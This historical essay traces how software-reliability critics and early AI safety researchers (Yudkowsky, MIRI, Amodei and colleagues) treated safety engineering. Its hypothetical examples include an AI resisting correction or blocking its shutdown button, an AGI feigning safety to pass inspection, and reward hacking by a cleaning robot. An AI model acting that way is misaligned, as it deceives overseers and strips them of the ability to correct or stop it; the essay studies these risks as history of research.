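He had spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and he thought they were "not nearly there yet". This had taught him that people overestimate their ability to design things. He saw no reason why they should do better with robots, engineered organisms or assemblers, all of which might be able to copy themselves. On the computer networks he had worked on, a program that copies itself out of control can at worst disable the network, but in the physical world the damage might be permanent.

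Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. He thought an active shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He compared such shields to SDI, which the reliability critics had written about, but he took his verdict on SDI from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who quoted the physicist Luis Alvarez. Joy could have cited Parnas, whose argument was more detailed and much closer to Joy's own field. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

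The Register (2000) noted Joy's belief that more reliable software would make the world safer and better, and commented that few would disagree. But near the end of his essay, Joy wrote that he could imagine coming to believe the opposite, and that he would then be morally obliged to stop working on reliability. His worry makes sense if unreliable software helps keep dangerous machines from working. More reliable software would then make each machine less likely to fail, but would also bring more powerful machines closer.

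### Jaron Lanier's reason for doubt

Later that year the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of experience. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that computers would soon become the masters of matter and life. He pointed out that computers could design ever better successors only if somebody first wrote the software to start the process, and he saw no evidence that humans could write it.

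Computer hardware was improving exponentially, but Lanier thought software was hardly improving at all. He blamed what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mistake can stop a whole program. The problem gets worse as programs grow, because programmers have to build on old code and join pieces that were never designed to fit together. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had once taken about an hour, but ten years later it ran overnight on a far faster machine, because there was more to index and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

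Lanier also answered people who expected programs to rewrite themselves, arguing that in every system he knew of, the parts that changed quickly could not change very much. Germs become resistant to a drug within years, but they would take an immensely long time to evolve into owls. He admitted that he could not show whether the trouble with software was human error or something in the nature of software, and he called this the most important question about the future of mankind if the futurists' scenarios were at all credible. He joked that if robots ever tried to consume humanity, a Windows crash would probably save us. He forecast a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everybody would work maintaining computers.

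Joy and Lanier agreed that people were bad at writing reliable software, but they disagreed about whether a machine has to be reliable before it can be powerful. The Therac-25 suggests that it doesn't, because its software was full of faults and it could still deliver a lethal beam. Lanier's argument depended on brittleness preventing very capable machines from existing at all. Language models can now write large amounts of software themselves, so his forecast has failed, although his complaints about the software of 2000 were mostly fair.

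Lanier did describe one danger that fits the older critique. Americans were taking on debt they did not need so that crude programs would give them better credit ratings. In his view, they were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. A bad program can do this kind of harm without becoming intelligent if people arrange their lives around it.

### Unreliable software as an objection to progress

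Other people mostly remembered the forecast. Cave's *Artificial Stupidity*, a magazine profile of Lanier, had a summary saying that computers were too dumb to take over the world. In 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier* similarly gave buggy software as the reason to expect help desks rather than a machine takeover.

The essay also reached the Extropians mailing list, where people who hoped technology would overcome death and other human limits discussed the singularity, the expected moment when machines would surpass human intelligence. The list leaned libertarian, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000, was a regular contributor. In September 2000 someone posted the essay under the heading *Lanier's losing his edge?*, complained of several non sequiturs and invited others to criticize it. Two months later a member posted it again in *A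 harrumph at the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2000), which introduced Lanier as a critic of enthusiasm for ideas like those on the list. Two short messages can't show what the whole list thought, but both presented the essay as an attack on the singularity, and neither mentioned the possibility that brittle software could make powerful machines more dangerous.

Kurzweil replied at greater length in *One Half an Argument*, which Edge published. He agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections, about people who deny the importance of subjective experience, but he did not accept that software was standing still. His website reprinted part of the manifesto as *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001), with an introduction that included the question of whether optimists were confusing better hardware with better software.

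Kurzweil returned to the matter in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He answered the charge that software is brittle by pointing to programs that landed aircraft and monitored patients in intensive care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. He was right that some critical software works very well, but he used this record to argue that progress would continue. He could also have asked how engineers had achieved it, what it had cost, and whether their methods would work on a machine that rewrote itself.

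This is probably one reason why the older critique appealed so little to the rationalist lineage. People who already expected superhuman AI were most likely to encounter the subject of unreliable software as an argument that such AI would never come, which they could answer and then set aside. Joy's version was harder to answer in this way, but he also demanded that researchers give up the work, and the Singularity Institute's founders wanted to build a superhuman AI that would be good for people.

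### A machine that works well and has the wrong goal

The danger that came to dominate their writing did not require a malfunction, because a machine could do harm while correctly pursuing its goal. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a 2003 paper, he imagined one whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

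A smaller case shows how this differs from a bug. A company has a faulty product and asks a program to choose among three plans. It has good forecasts of what each plan would do in a week:

| Plan | Unhappy customers | Complaints received |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 200 |
| Repair the product | 600 | 120 |
| Hide the phone number | 1,200 | 20 |

Suppose the company gives the program the right goal, the fewest unhappy customers, but a bug makes it sort numbers like words, by the first digit and then the next. It therefore ranks 1,000 as lower than 600 and chooses to do nothing. After a programmer fixes the bug, the program chooses to repair the product.

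Now suppose the company asks for the fewest complaints instead. The bug makes the program rank 120 complaints ahead of 20, so it happens to repair the product, as everybody wanted. Once the programmer fixes the bug, the program hides the phone number, and 1,200 customers are unhappy. Fixing the bug helped when the goal was right, but here it removes the customers' only protection from the wrong goal.

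A more capable program would make this worse, because it could devise its own plans. If the company forbade it to hide the phone number, it might leave callers on hold for an hour. It might also predict that it would receive fewer complaints next month if nobody changed its goal, so preventing the change would serve that goal. A sorting error does not give a program any such reason to resist correction. Three independently written versions would not help either, since they would all vote to hide the phone number.

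The reliability critics had already covered part of this, since "fewest complaints" is a bad specification, like the one for Smith's factoring program. But Smith did not describe a machine that searches for ways to satisfy its specification, finds some its designers never thought of, and may resist correction. By 2026, AI systems had begun to pursue unintended goals in practice, so this part of the futurists' argument has held up well.

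### What Yudkowsky took from engineering

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make mistakes when they gave an AI its goals. He therefore wanted the AI to treat those goals as a rough description of its programmers' intent, and to accept corrections as information about that intent. Safety engineers also expect errors and design systems that can recover from them. Unusually, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to recover through its own reasoning, whereas on the Therac-25 a circuit independent of the software finally protected patients.

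Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known early paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), divides failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so it would do no good even if they succeeded. Engineers have long made a similar distinction between verification and validation.

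Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure is a story, possibly a legend, about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on pictures they had held back for testing but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces. He suggested that a powerful machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles.

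The smile machine complicates the contrast between bugs and wrong goals. It pursues its goal well, but it has that goal because its training went wrong. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and its programmers were watching, and badly once it was powerful. This resembles the critics' complaint that nobody could test SDI under realistic conditions before a war.

Yudkowsky's 2008 paper cites work on evolutionary psychology, the history of the atomic bomb, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 article on an "intelligence explosion" and Hibbard's proposal, but nothing by Parnas, Smith or Leveson. He doesn't explain the omission, which would be surprising if he had studied their work and found it inadequate. The simplest explanation is that he didn't know about it. He was five when Parnas resigned, and he educated himself instead of going to university, so he would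 not have taken the kind of course on SDI that computing students took.

### Norbert Wiener's warning

Both traditions trace back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science in 1960, he considered machines that act too quickly for people to step in. He wrote that before starting one, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

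The first half of this warning, about speed, describes SDI and launch-on-warning, and the second half is the problem of alignment. Wiener combined them in the example of a machine that learns by playing war games and might one day decide when to fire nuclear weapons. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine could win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

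CPSR named its annual award after Wiener and gave the first one, in 1987, to Parnas. Alignment researchers later often quoted Wiener's sentence about purposes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell does in *Human Compatible* (2019). Lanier also praised Wiener, for exploring how far one could take the comparison between steering a ship and a feedback device such as a thermostat. But people in each group could read Wiener without reading one another, so their shared admiration for him is no evidence of contact.

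### How much politics can explain

The documents contain little evidence that the reliability critics and the futurists ignored each other's work because they disliked each other's politics. The critics did include peace activists, and many futurists were libertarians who wanted technology to move faster.

Drexler came out of the L5 Society, founded in 1975 to promote settlements in space. In *Have We Changed Our Goals?*, Drexler (1983) wrote that newcomers were confused about what the society stood for, because some saw only enthusiasts for space settlement while others complained that it no longer talked about settlements. Its members could hardly avoid the dispute over weapons in space, and the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier* describes space advocates on both sides. Drexler objected that missile defences would feed the arms race, an argument many CPSR members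 could have accepted.

Libertarian politics did not always keep people away from CPSR either. John Gilmore had helped to found the group that rescued CPSR in 1990. Joy was a successful industrialist with no hostility to technology, and he came closer to the critics' argument than any other writer in this group. None of the essays and papers by Drexler, Joy, Lanier, Yudkowsky or Bostrom dismisses the reliability critics as disarmament campaigners. Politics may still have affected who met whom, though published work would seldom show this. That politics led these writers to ignore the critique remains a guess, whereas the missing citations, Yudkowsky's education and the use of brittle software as an argument against AI progress are on record.

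## Early AI safety researchers consider safety-critical engineering, 2007 to 2015

Yudkowsky's 2008 paper cited no safety engineers, but within five years his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was reading their work to learn how engineers judge whether AI is safe enough for uses such as medicine and flight control. He reported his findings in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013).

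Muehlhauser described a common view that people can learn something about a system by testing it from the outside, and more if they can also inspect its reasoning. The most powerful methods, such as neural networks, were among the hardest to inspect. Logic-based programs were easier, and engineers could sometimes prove things about them. But Muehlhauser also quoted the medical AI researcher John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that such a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to foresee the conditions of use. Smith had made the same point earlier, using the example of the moon over Thule.

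In a footnote, Muehlhauser cited Peter Neumann, the moderator of the RISKS Forum, on Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, partly because its Aegis missile system had a confusing display. Muehlhauser also recommended Neumann's long list of computer failures. So by August 2013, at least one leader of the rationalist lineage had found the reliability critics' main collection of evidence. But he used it for an example of bad screen design and did not mention Parnas, Smith or SDI.

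He announced the survey in a LessWrong post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. He said he hoped to start a discussion about which parts of the engineers' view were wrong or did not apply well to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. He soon had that discussion with a colleague.

### A thousand trials and the next one

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published an edited 62-page transcript and a summary of their disagreements that all five approved.

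Early AI safety researchers disagreed about whether people would have to design an AI for safety from the beginning. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about an autopilot's behavior choose a very different design from engineers who just want to get one working with as little effort as possible. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which nobody would have built with such guarantees in mind.

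Later he brought up Mars robots, whose builders test some parts statistically, prove things about others and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors. Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy environment because there is so little in it. Yudkowsky said that comparisons with Mars probes or space shuttle software might help people who didn't yet understand how much work such systems take. But he thought a superintelligence would be harder, because it would face untested conditions and change its own code. Muehlhauser agreed that it would be a lot harder.

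The point about conditions was statistical. Yudkowsky said he would trust a thousand successful trials if they were all independent draws from the same barrel, because the next trial would then have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

To see where this number comes from, imagine you draw a ball from a barrel a thousand times, putting it back and shaking the barrel after each draw, and get a white ball every time. If you started with no idea how many of the balls were black, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(1,000 + 2), or just under one in a thousand, by a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession. This is a rough estimate, because a barrel with three black balls in every thousand would still give you a thousand white ones about 5 per cent of the time.

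The method works even for software, which can behave quite differently in similar cases, as long as the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. A thousand random trials would have about a 98 per cent chance of triggering a fault that appears on one pass in 256, like the one in the Therac-25 at Yakima.

But suppose that one in ten of the situations a machine encounters in use is unlike anything in its trials, and that it might fail in all of them. A thousand successes then support only the claim that it fails less than about 10 per cent of the time, which is roughly a hundred times weaker than if the trials had covered every kind of situation. Yudkowsky expected the move to superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could have varied beforehand, so programmers would learn very little from trials of the weaker machine.

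Parnas had argued much the same about testing SDI, but in his case an enemy would have created the new conditions. In Yudkowsky's, the machine creates them by becoming more capable, so they could arise without an attack.

Steinhardt did not see why this change should be special. He said that the world changes all the time, and that an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. That's a good reply for changes a system meets often while it is weak. But an AI gains the ability to overpower people at most once, and that change can't be rehearsed any more than the war SDI was meant for could be.

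Yudkowsky's other reason was that errors accumulate when an AI modifies itself. If an AI rewrites itself a thousand times and each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling its goals, the chance that at least one rewrite spoils them is about 63 per cent. He therefore wanted something close to a mathematical proof for the part of the AI that approves changes. He did not want to prove theorems about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly. Muehlhauser added that engineers already verified the core of some decision-making programs in this way, although they "can't formally verify against the universe". Smith had described the same limit of correctness proofs 28 years earlier, but nobody at the meeting mentioned him.

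### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Yudkowsky's main example was again the AI that fills the world with artificial smiles. At first it can produce smiles only by making people happy, so its programmers see ten thousand good results before anything goes wrong. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

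Amodei then raised a different possibility, that an AI trained in a virtual world might have false assumptions about the real one built in without anybody noticing. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound like "a very world-ending AI". He explained that a machine with a false belief, such as that things fall upwards, will notice its mistake or stop working, whereas nothing in the world corrects a machine that has the wrong goal.

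He was thinking of AIs that would have to outwit people to do great harm, and his argument is strong for those. It doesn't work for the machines the reliability critics wrote about. The warning system at Thule, which had a false assumption nobody had noticed, couldn't have outwitted anyone. It was dangerous because it was part of a system that could launch nuclear weapons. If people give an unintelligent machine the power to end the world, its false assumptions matter a great deal, and people may get only one chance to discover them.

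### The shutdown button

Near the end of the conversation, Yudkowsky asked for an AI that would keep its own shutdown button while it rewrote itself. Steinhardt suggested a general solution, which was to run any program but make it check a certain input every thousand steps or so and stop if the input was a one. He was certain that researchers in program verification had already solved small variations on this problem.

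Yudkowsky thought this missed the difficulty, because it described the machine that the mind was running on. The mind could build itself a new machine without that feature, or leave the feature alone and stop people from using it. For example, an AI that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks will build a lower stack if somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to block anyone who reaches for the button. Steinhardt tried adding a rule that the AI must always shut down when the signal comes. Yudkowsky asked whether that AI would still block a person reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would.

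This exchange is the best evidence in the transcript that the two traditions were concerned with different machines. On the Therac-25, an independent circuit that cut off the beam was enough to protect patients, because the machine had no goals that could lead it to interfere with the circuit. Verification can show that a program stops when it receives a signal, but nobody at the meeting knew how to design a capable AI that would not try to control whether the signal came. Steinhardt accepted that the problem was real but did not want to start there, because he thought it depended on solving several others first.

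Yudkowsky admired one neighbouring field, computer security, because its researchers routinely attack their own designs. He complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe hardly ever did this. Muehlhauser again raised safety engineering, asking what would happen if the group considered the standard view among people who work on safety-critical systems. Some people he talked to were content with weaker guarantees for AGI than those engineers already demanded for autopilots, which are far less powerful. Nobody answered his question, and Steinhardt moved on to a research problem he had heard about from someone else.

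### "Trustworthy autonomous programs"

Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked again on 21 January 2014. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary of the conversation, so the wording may not be theirs. Steinhardt thought the way MIRI presented the problem was putting other researchers off. He would have started much as the reliability critics had, with the harm that badly engineered systems had already done. He would then have pointed out that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, and concluded that somebody had to work out how to prevent unacceptable software errors.

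Muehlhauser replied that he had already written a draft along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people were unenthusiastic about it because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all". He still thought the approach was worthwhile, but doubted it would interest researchers in the problems Yudkowsky cared about.

His worry had some basis in experience. At MIRI's workshops, he had noticed that people who treated its questions as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on something close to the subject without producing anything useful for AI safety. An appeal to bad engineering would have attracted many more people, most of whom would have known even less about what MIRI wanted. But MIRI could hardly be sure which work would turn out to be valuable.

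Steinhardt thought a large advantage of the appeal to engineering was that people could accept it without accepting MIRI's other views. He did not share all of those views himself, but he thought the safety of autonomous systems was very important. He also named a problem that both sides could work on. Researchers were fairly good at proving that a program met its formal requirements, but turning what people want into formal requirements, the step that went wrong in Smith's factoring program, was much harder, and few had tried it.

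Muehlhauser hoped that engineers could verify a small core that made the AI's decisions and let the rest of the AI use whatever methods worked. His example was seL4, the central part of an operating system, which the computer scientist Gerwin Klein and his colleagues had proved correct. It had roughly 10,000 lines of code, about twenty times as many as the largest programs for which Parnas had seen proofs. Muehlhauser thought that in a couple of decades people might do the same for something "a few orders of magnitude larger". A program three orders of magnitude larger would have ten million lines, the estimate for SDI that Smith had cited. Muehlhauser acknowledged that verification would still leave open the question of what the AI should value.

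### Interviews with specialists

Muehlhauser also interviewed people who built systems that had to be reliable. He spoke to Johann Schumann, who checked air traffic control software at NASA's Ames centre, for MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014). MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014) covers redesigning computers for security, and MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* covers proofs for space software. Another interviewee, Roger Schell, came from the Cold War military. He was a retired US Air Force colonel, interviewed in MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), and Yost (2012), in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell*, calls him one of the foremost authorities on high-assurance security.

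Some of what these people told him supported MIRI's view that AGI was a new kind of problem. One of the main points in MIRI's interview with Klein is that if you could build a system with truly unexpected behaviour, you couldn't make it safe. CPSR had told DARPA something similar in 1984.

The most substantial interview on this question was with John Fox, whose 1993 work Muehlhauser had quoted. In MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox described a project he had set up in the early 1990s to design AI that people could trust in dangerous settings, mainly medicine. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care to everyone their products might harm, as drug companies must. He now called this naive and said that companies selling AI tools concentrated on getting and keeping customers, while safety "always takes a back seat". He expected that AI would need regulation.

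Fox thought standard engineering methods, such as the hazard and operability study, were probably adequate for simple household robots. In such a study, a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each part deviated from its intended behaviour. But he saw no convincing reason to think that current techniques could guarantee the safety of an AGI, since people would expect it to deal with dangers its designers could not anticipate. Fox, a specialist in safety-critical AI, therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that the existing methods were insufficient. He did not conclude that they were irrelevant, and he suggested that each group could learn from the other.

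Muehlhauser also wanted to know how early people can usefully start work on a danger. Interviewing the security researcher Jonathan Millen for MIRI, he asked whether people in computer security had ever begun work on a problem decades ahead. Millen said that research usually starts when somebody notices an existing weakness, and that long-term efforts are risky because their results may prove inadequate. Neumann (2015) made a related complaint to computer scientists in the ACM's magazine. *Far-Sighted Thinking About Deleterious Computer-Related Events* criticised short-term thinking that neglects trustworthy systems and recommended planning for major disasters. Neumann and MIRI had both come to care about preparing early, but they campaigned separately.

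MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a 2014 introduction that draws on these interviews, describes work on verification and on requirements, which involves working out what the specification of a safe AGI should be. MIRI chose to focus mostly on requirements "rather than building on the formal verification literature" because it expected this to improve its understanding of the whole problem, and because very few people were working on requirements, while verification was already an established field.

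The introduction gives another reason to think ordinary methods would not be enough. An AGI that can model the world can also model its programmers. If it predicts that passing a safety inspection will help it achieve more of its goals, it may try to look safer than it is. Engineers had long known that companies could mislead inspectors, but a radar or a radiation machine could not do so itself.

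People who had read some of the relevant literature made this decision deliberately and published their reasons. It was much milder than a rejection, since MIRI called the two kinds of work complementary and listed verification projects it wanted others to take up. It also came after Yudkowsky had settled on his main ideas. He had been writing about how to give an AI the right goals since 2001, and none of the evidence suggests that he first studied safety engineering and then turned away from it.

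### The nuclear history they used

People in the rationalist lineage did think about the Cold War. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed that they remember 26 September as Petrov Day. On that date in 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

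LessWrong's members have marked Petrov Day with small ceremonies and, from 2019, with a button that could take down the site's front page. In 2020 the page went down after someone posing as an administrator messaged a user and tricked them into entering their launch code.

Petrov's story is almost the same as the one Smith told about Thule. In each case, designers had failed to consider something in the sky, and officers doubted the machine because they had information it lacked. CPSR's writers could not have used Petrov as an example in the 1980s, because his story only became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Petrov Day focuses on Petrov and his decision. Smith would probably have focused more on the satellites and what else their designers had left out.

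Early AI safety researchers' other favourite examples were also about what scientists do when they foresee a danger. At the October 2013 meeting, according to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent years trying to get others to take it seriously. Albert Einstein eventually signed a letter to President Roosevelt, who paid attention. Yudkowsky doubted that a president in 2013 would. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to act on a danger, and Karnofsky suggested studying how people had handled dangerous technologies in the past.

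In 2015 the researcher Katja Grace wrote two such studies for MIRI. One was about Szilard, who also tried to persuade physicists to keep their results secret so that Germany could not use them. The other was about the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* reports that the biologists were worried about immediate dangers, which turned out to be practically non-existent. It adds that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety and may have averted regulation. Whether averting regulation was good depends on whether the work should have been regulated.

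The campaign against SDI would have suited Karnofsky's suggestion at least as well. It was a public warning about a technology that nobody had built yet, and its effect could be studied. MIRI studied physicists and biologists instead, which suggests that its staff did not know about the campaign or did not see it as a precedent. They seem unlikely to have avoided it because they disliked disarmament politics, since they chose to celebrate a man for helping to prevent a nuclear war.

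### Rockets and cannonballs

By the end of 2015, MIRI had settled on an explanation of how its work differed from engineering. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, gave this explanation that December in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* and credited the idea behind it to Yudkowsky.

Soares asked readers to imagine people who have learned to fly but don't know calculus or the laws of planetary motion, and who want to land on the Moon. Safety engineers would make sure the rocket's materials could withstand the launch and the crew could escape if something went wrong. Other people would choose where to land, a task called target selection. But nobody could yet work out a path to the Moon, and a rocket pointed straight at it would miss, however well built. Soares called the missing theory rocket alignment and thought AI needed an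 equivalent, a theory of how to direct a powerful system towards any particular goal at all.

This explains why MIRI's research looked so remote from real software. Someone studying rockets might first ask how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. The answer is horizontally, at about 7.9 kilometres per second. Nobody will ever do this, but people who can't work it out are not ready to go to the Moon. One of MIRI's idealised problems of this kind was logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical facts you haven't had time to work out. The usual theories of rational choice assume an agent that already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real machine can know.

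The term "safety engineering" already had another meaning in AI safety. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox (not the John Fox whom Muehlhauser interviewed) had called for "a new science" of that name, whose aim would be AI that provably kept human-friendly values even as it improved itself. Soares noted that MIRI would call some of this alignment research. Yampolskiy and Fox cited Joy, Drexler, the Asilomar statement, several works by Yudkowsky, and research on keeping adaptive programs within set limits. But they cited very little from the existing discipline of safety engineering, and their references do not include Parnas, Leveson, Neumann or Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on industrial accidents.

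Soares's distinction is right about what was missing in 2015. No amount of work on materials or spare parts would have produced an AI that doesn't stop you from pressing its shutdown button. But the distinction is much less clear in practice than in his analogy, as NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 shows. One team's software gave the effect of the spacecraft's thruster firings in American units, and another team's software expected metric ones. The numbers were wrong by a factor of about 4.5, and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere. Scientists had understood the theory of its path for centuries, but it was lost because of an ordinary engineering mistake, of the kind that safety engineers look for where two teams' work meets.

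Soares's version of safety engineering is also narrower than the discipline. Leveson and others who work on system safety are as concerned with wrong specifications as with broken parts. They would recognise the mistake of the company that asked for the fewest complaints when it wanted the fewest unhappy customers. In Soares's scheme, it is unclear whether this mistake is a failure of alignment or of target selection.

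Soares considered safety engineering indispensable but inseparable from building the systems, so he expected the people who built AI to do it as a normal part of their work. John Fox's experience suggested otherwise, as did the Therac-25, which became safer only under pressure from regulators and hospitals. Soares also preferred abstract research because future AI might not resemble any existing software. But the most capable systems of the following decade were neural networks, which were already in wide use when he wrote. Engineers who had begun working on the safety of those networks in 2015 would have had a head start.

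## How machine learning researchers defined AI safety from 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference where AI researchers discussed the future of their field. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) listed examples of such research. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so other researchers probably took the list more seriously than they would have taken one from MIRI.

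"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) splits the problem of robustness into verification, validity, security and control. The first two match what engineers call verification and validation. Security deals with attackers, and control deals with whether people can still correct a system if they discover, once it is running, that they built it wrong.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) explains that a proof about an AI system shows that the system will meet its requirements if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. The system can still let people down if the assumptions are false, as they were when the early-warning system at Thule reported the rising moon as a missile attack, or if the requirements are wrong. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as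 much dirt as possible. It can pick up 50 grams, tip them out and pick them up again, scoring 100 grams on a floor that only had 50. A proof can't catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

Smith had made the same argument in 1985, but Russell and colleagues cite neither him nor any other reliability critic in their discussion of proof. They do cite work by engineers, including Gerwin Klein's proof of seL4, a book on neural networks by Johann Schumann and a paper on secure computers co-written by Benjamin Pierce. Muehlhauser had interviewed all three for MIRI, and the authors thank him for his feedback. Some of what MIRI learned from these specialists may have reached machine learning researchers through him, though Russell could easily have known the work already.

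They also asked whether autonomous weapons might lead to accidental wars. Borning's 1987 article covered a similar subject, but the work they cited on this question was a 2008 paper about robots in war.

### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set much of AI safety's early technical agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had taken part in the 2013 conversation with MIRI. The six wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They thought discussions of superintelligence often lacked precision, and that people could discuss accidents usefully without extreme scenarios.

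"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined an accident as a case where a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
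|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | It switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective is too expensive to do often | It has to guess whether a stray phone is rubbish |
| Safe exploration | The system does harm while trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
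| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | It cleans a factory floor as if it were an office |

Side effects show how quickly these problems become difficult. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. The direct route takes three seconds but breaks a vase, while the route around it takes five. The robot therefore scores 7 points if it breaks the vase and 5 if it avoids it. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a 5-point penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might break.

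Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. If the robot loses points for every difference from how the room was at the start, it has a reason to undo other people's changes too, such as by taking away a cup someone has put on a desk. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy.

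Another idea was to penalise the robot for having influence, even if it never used it. One existing measure of influence counts a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not. A robot penalised this way might also break a vase to remove its power to break it later.

Safety engineers define an accident as an event that causes a loss, whatever the designer intended, and its causes can include managers, operators and maintenance. Amodei and colleagues instead started from the designer's intention. This let them treat a broken vase and Yudkowsky's smile machine as examples of the same problem, which connected practical machine learning to alignment. But it excluded much of what an ordinary accident investigation covers. The editing fault in the Therac-25 fits their definition well enough, but AECL's assurance to a hospital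 that an overdose was impossible fits none of the five headings, although it helped the accidents continue.

### The works they cited

*Concrete Problems* lists 170 references, none of them by Parnas, Smith, Borning, Neumann, Leveson or the accident sociologist Charles Perrow. It does cite John McCarthy, who had argued about SDI in the 1980s, but for a 1969 paper on the philosophy of AI. Amodei and colleagues remark that unintended results are a problem in almost any engineering discipline, and in that sentence they cite only an essay by Steinhardt, one of the six authors.

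In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues gave one paragraph, with three references, to researchers who study the safety of machines that act on the physical world. They praised the "impressive and successful effort" to verify an aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that this work had paid little attention to modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible". The next paragraph, on futurists including MIRI, has eleven references. Amodei and colleagues found MIRI's work more philosophical than their own, but they seem to have known it much better than safety engineering.

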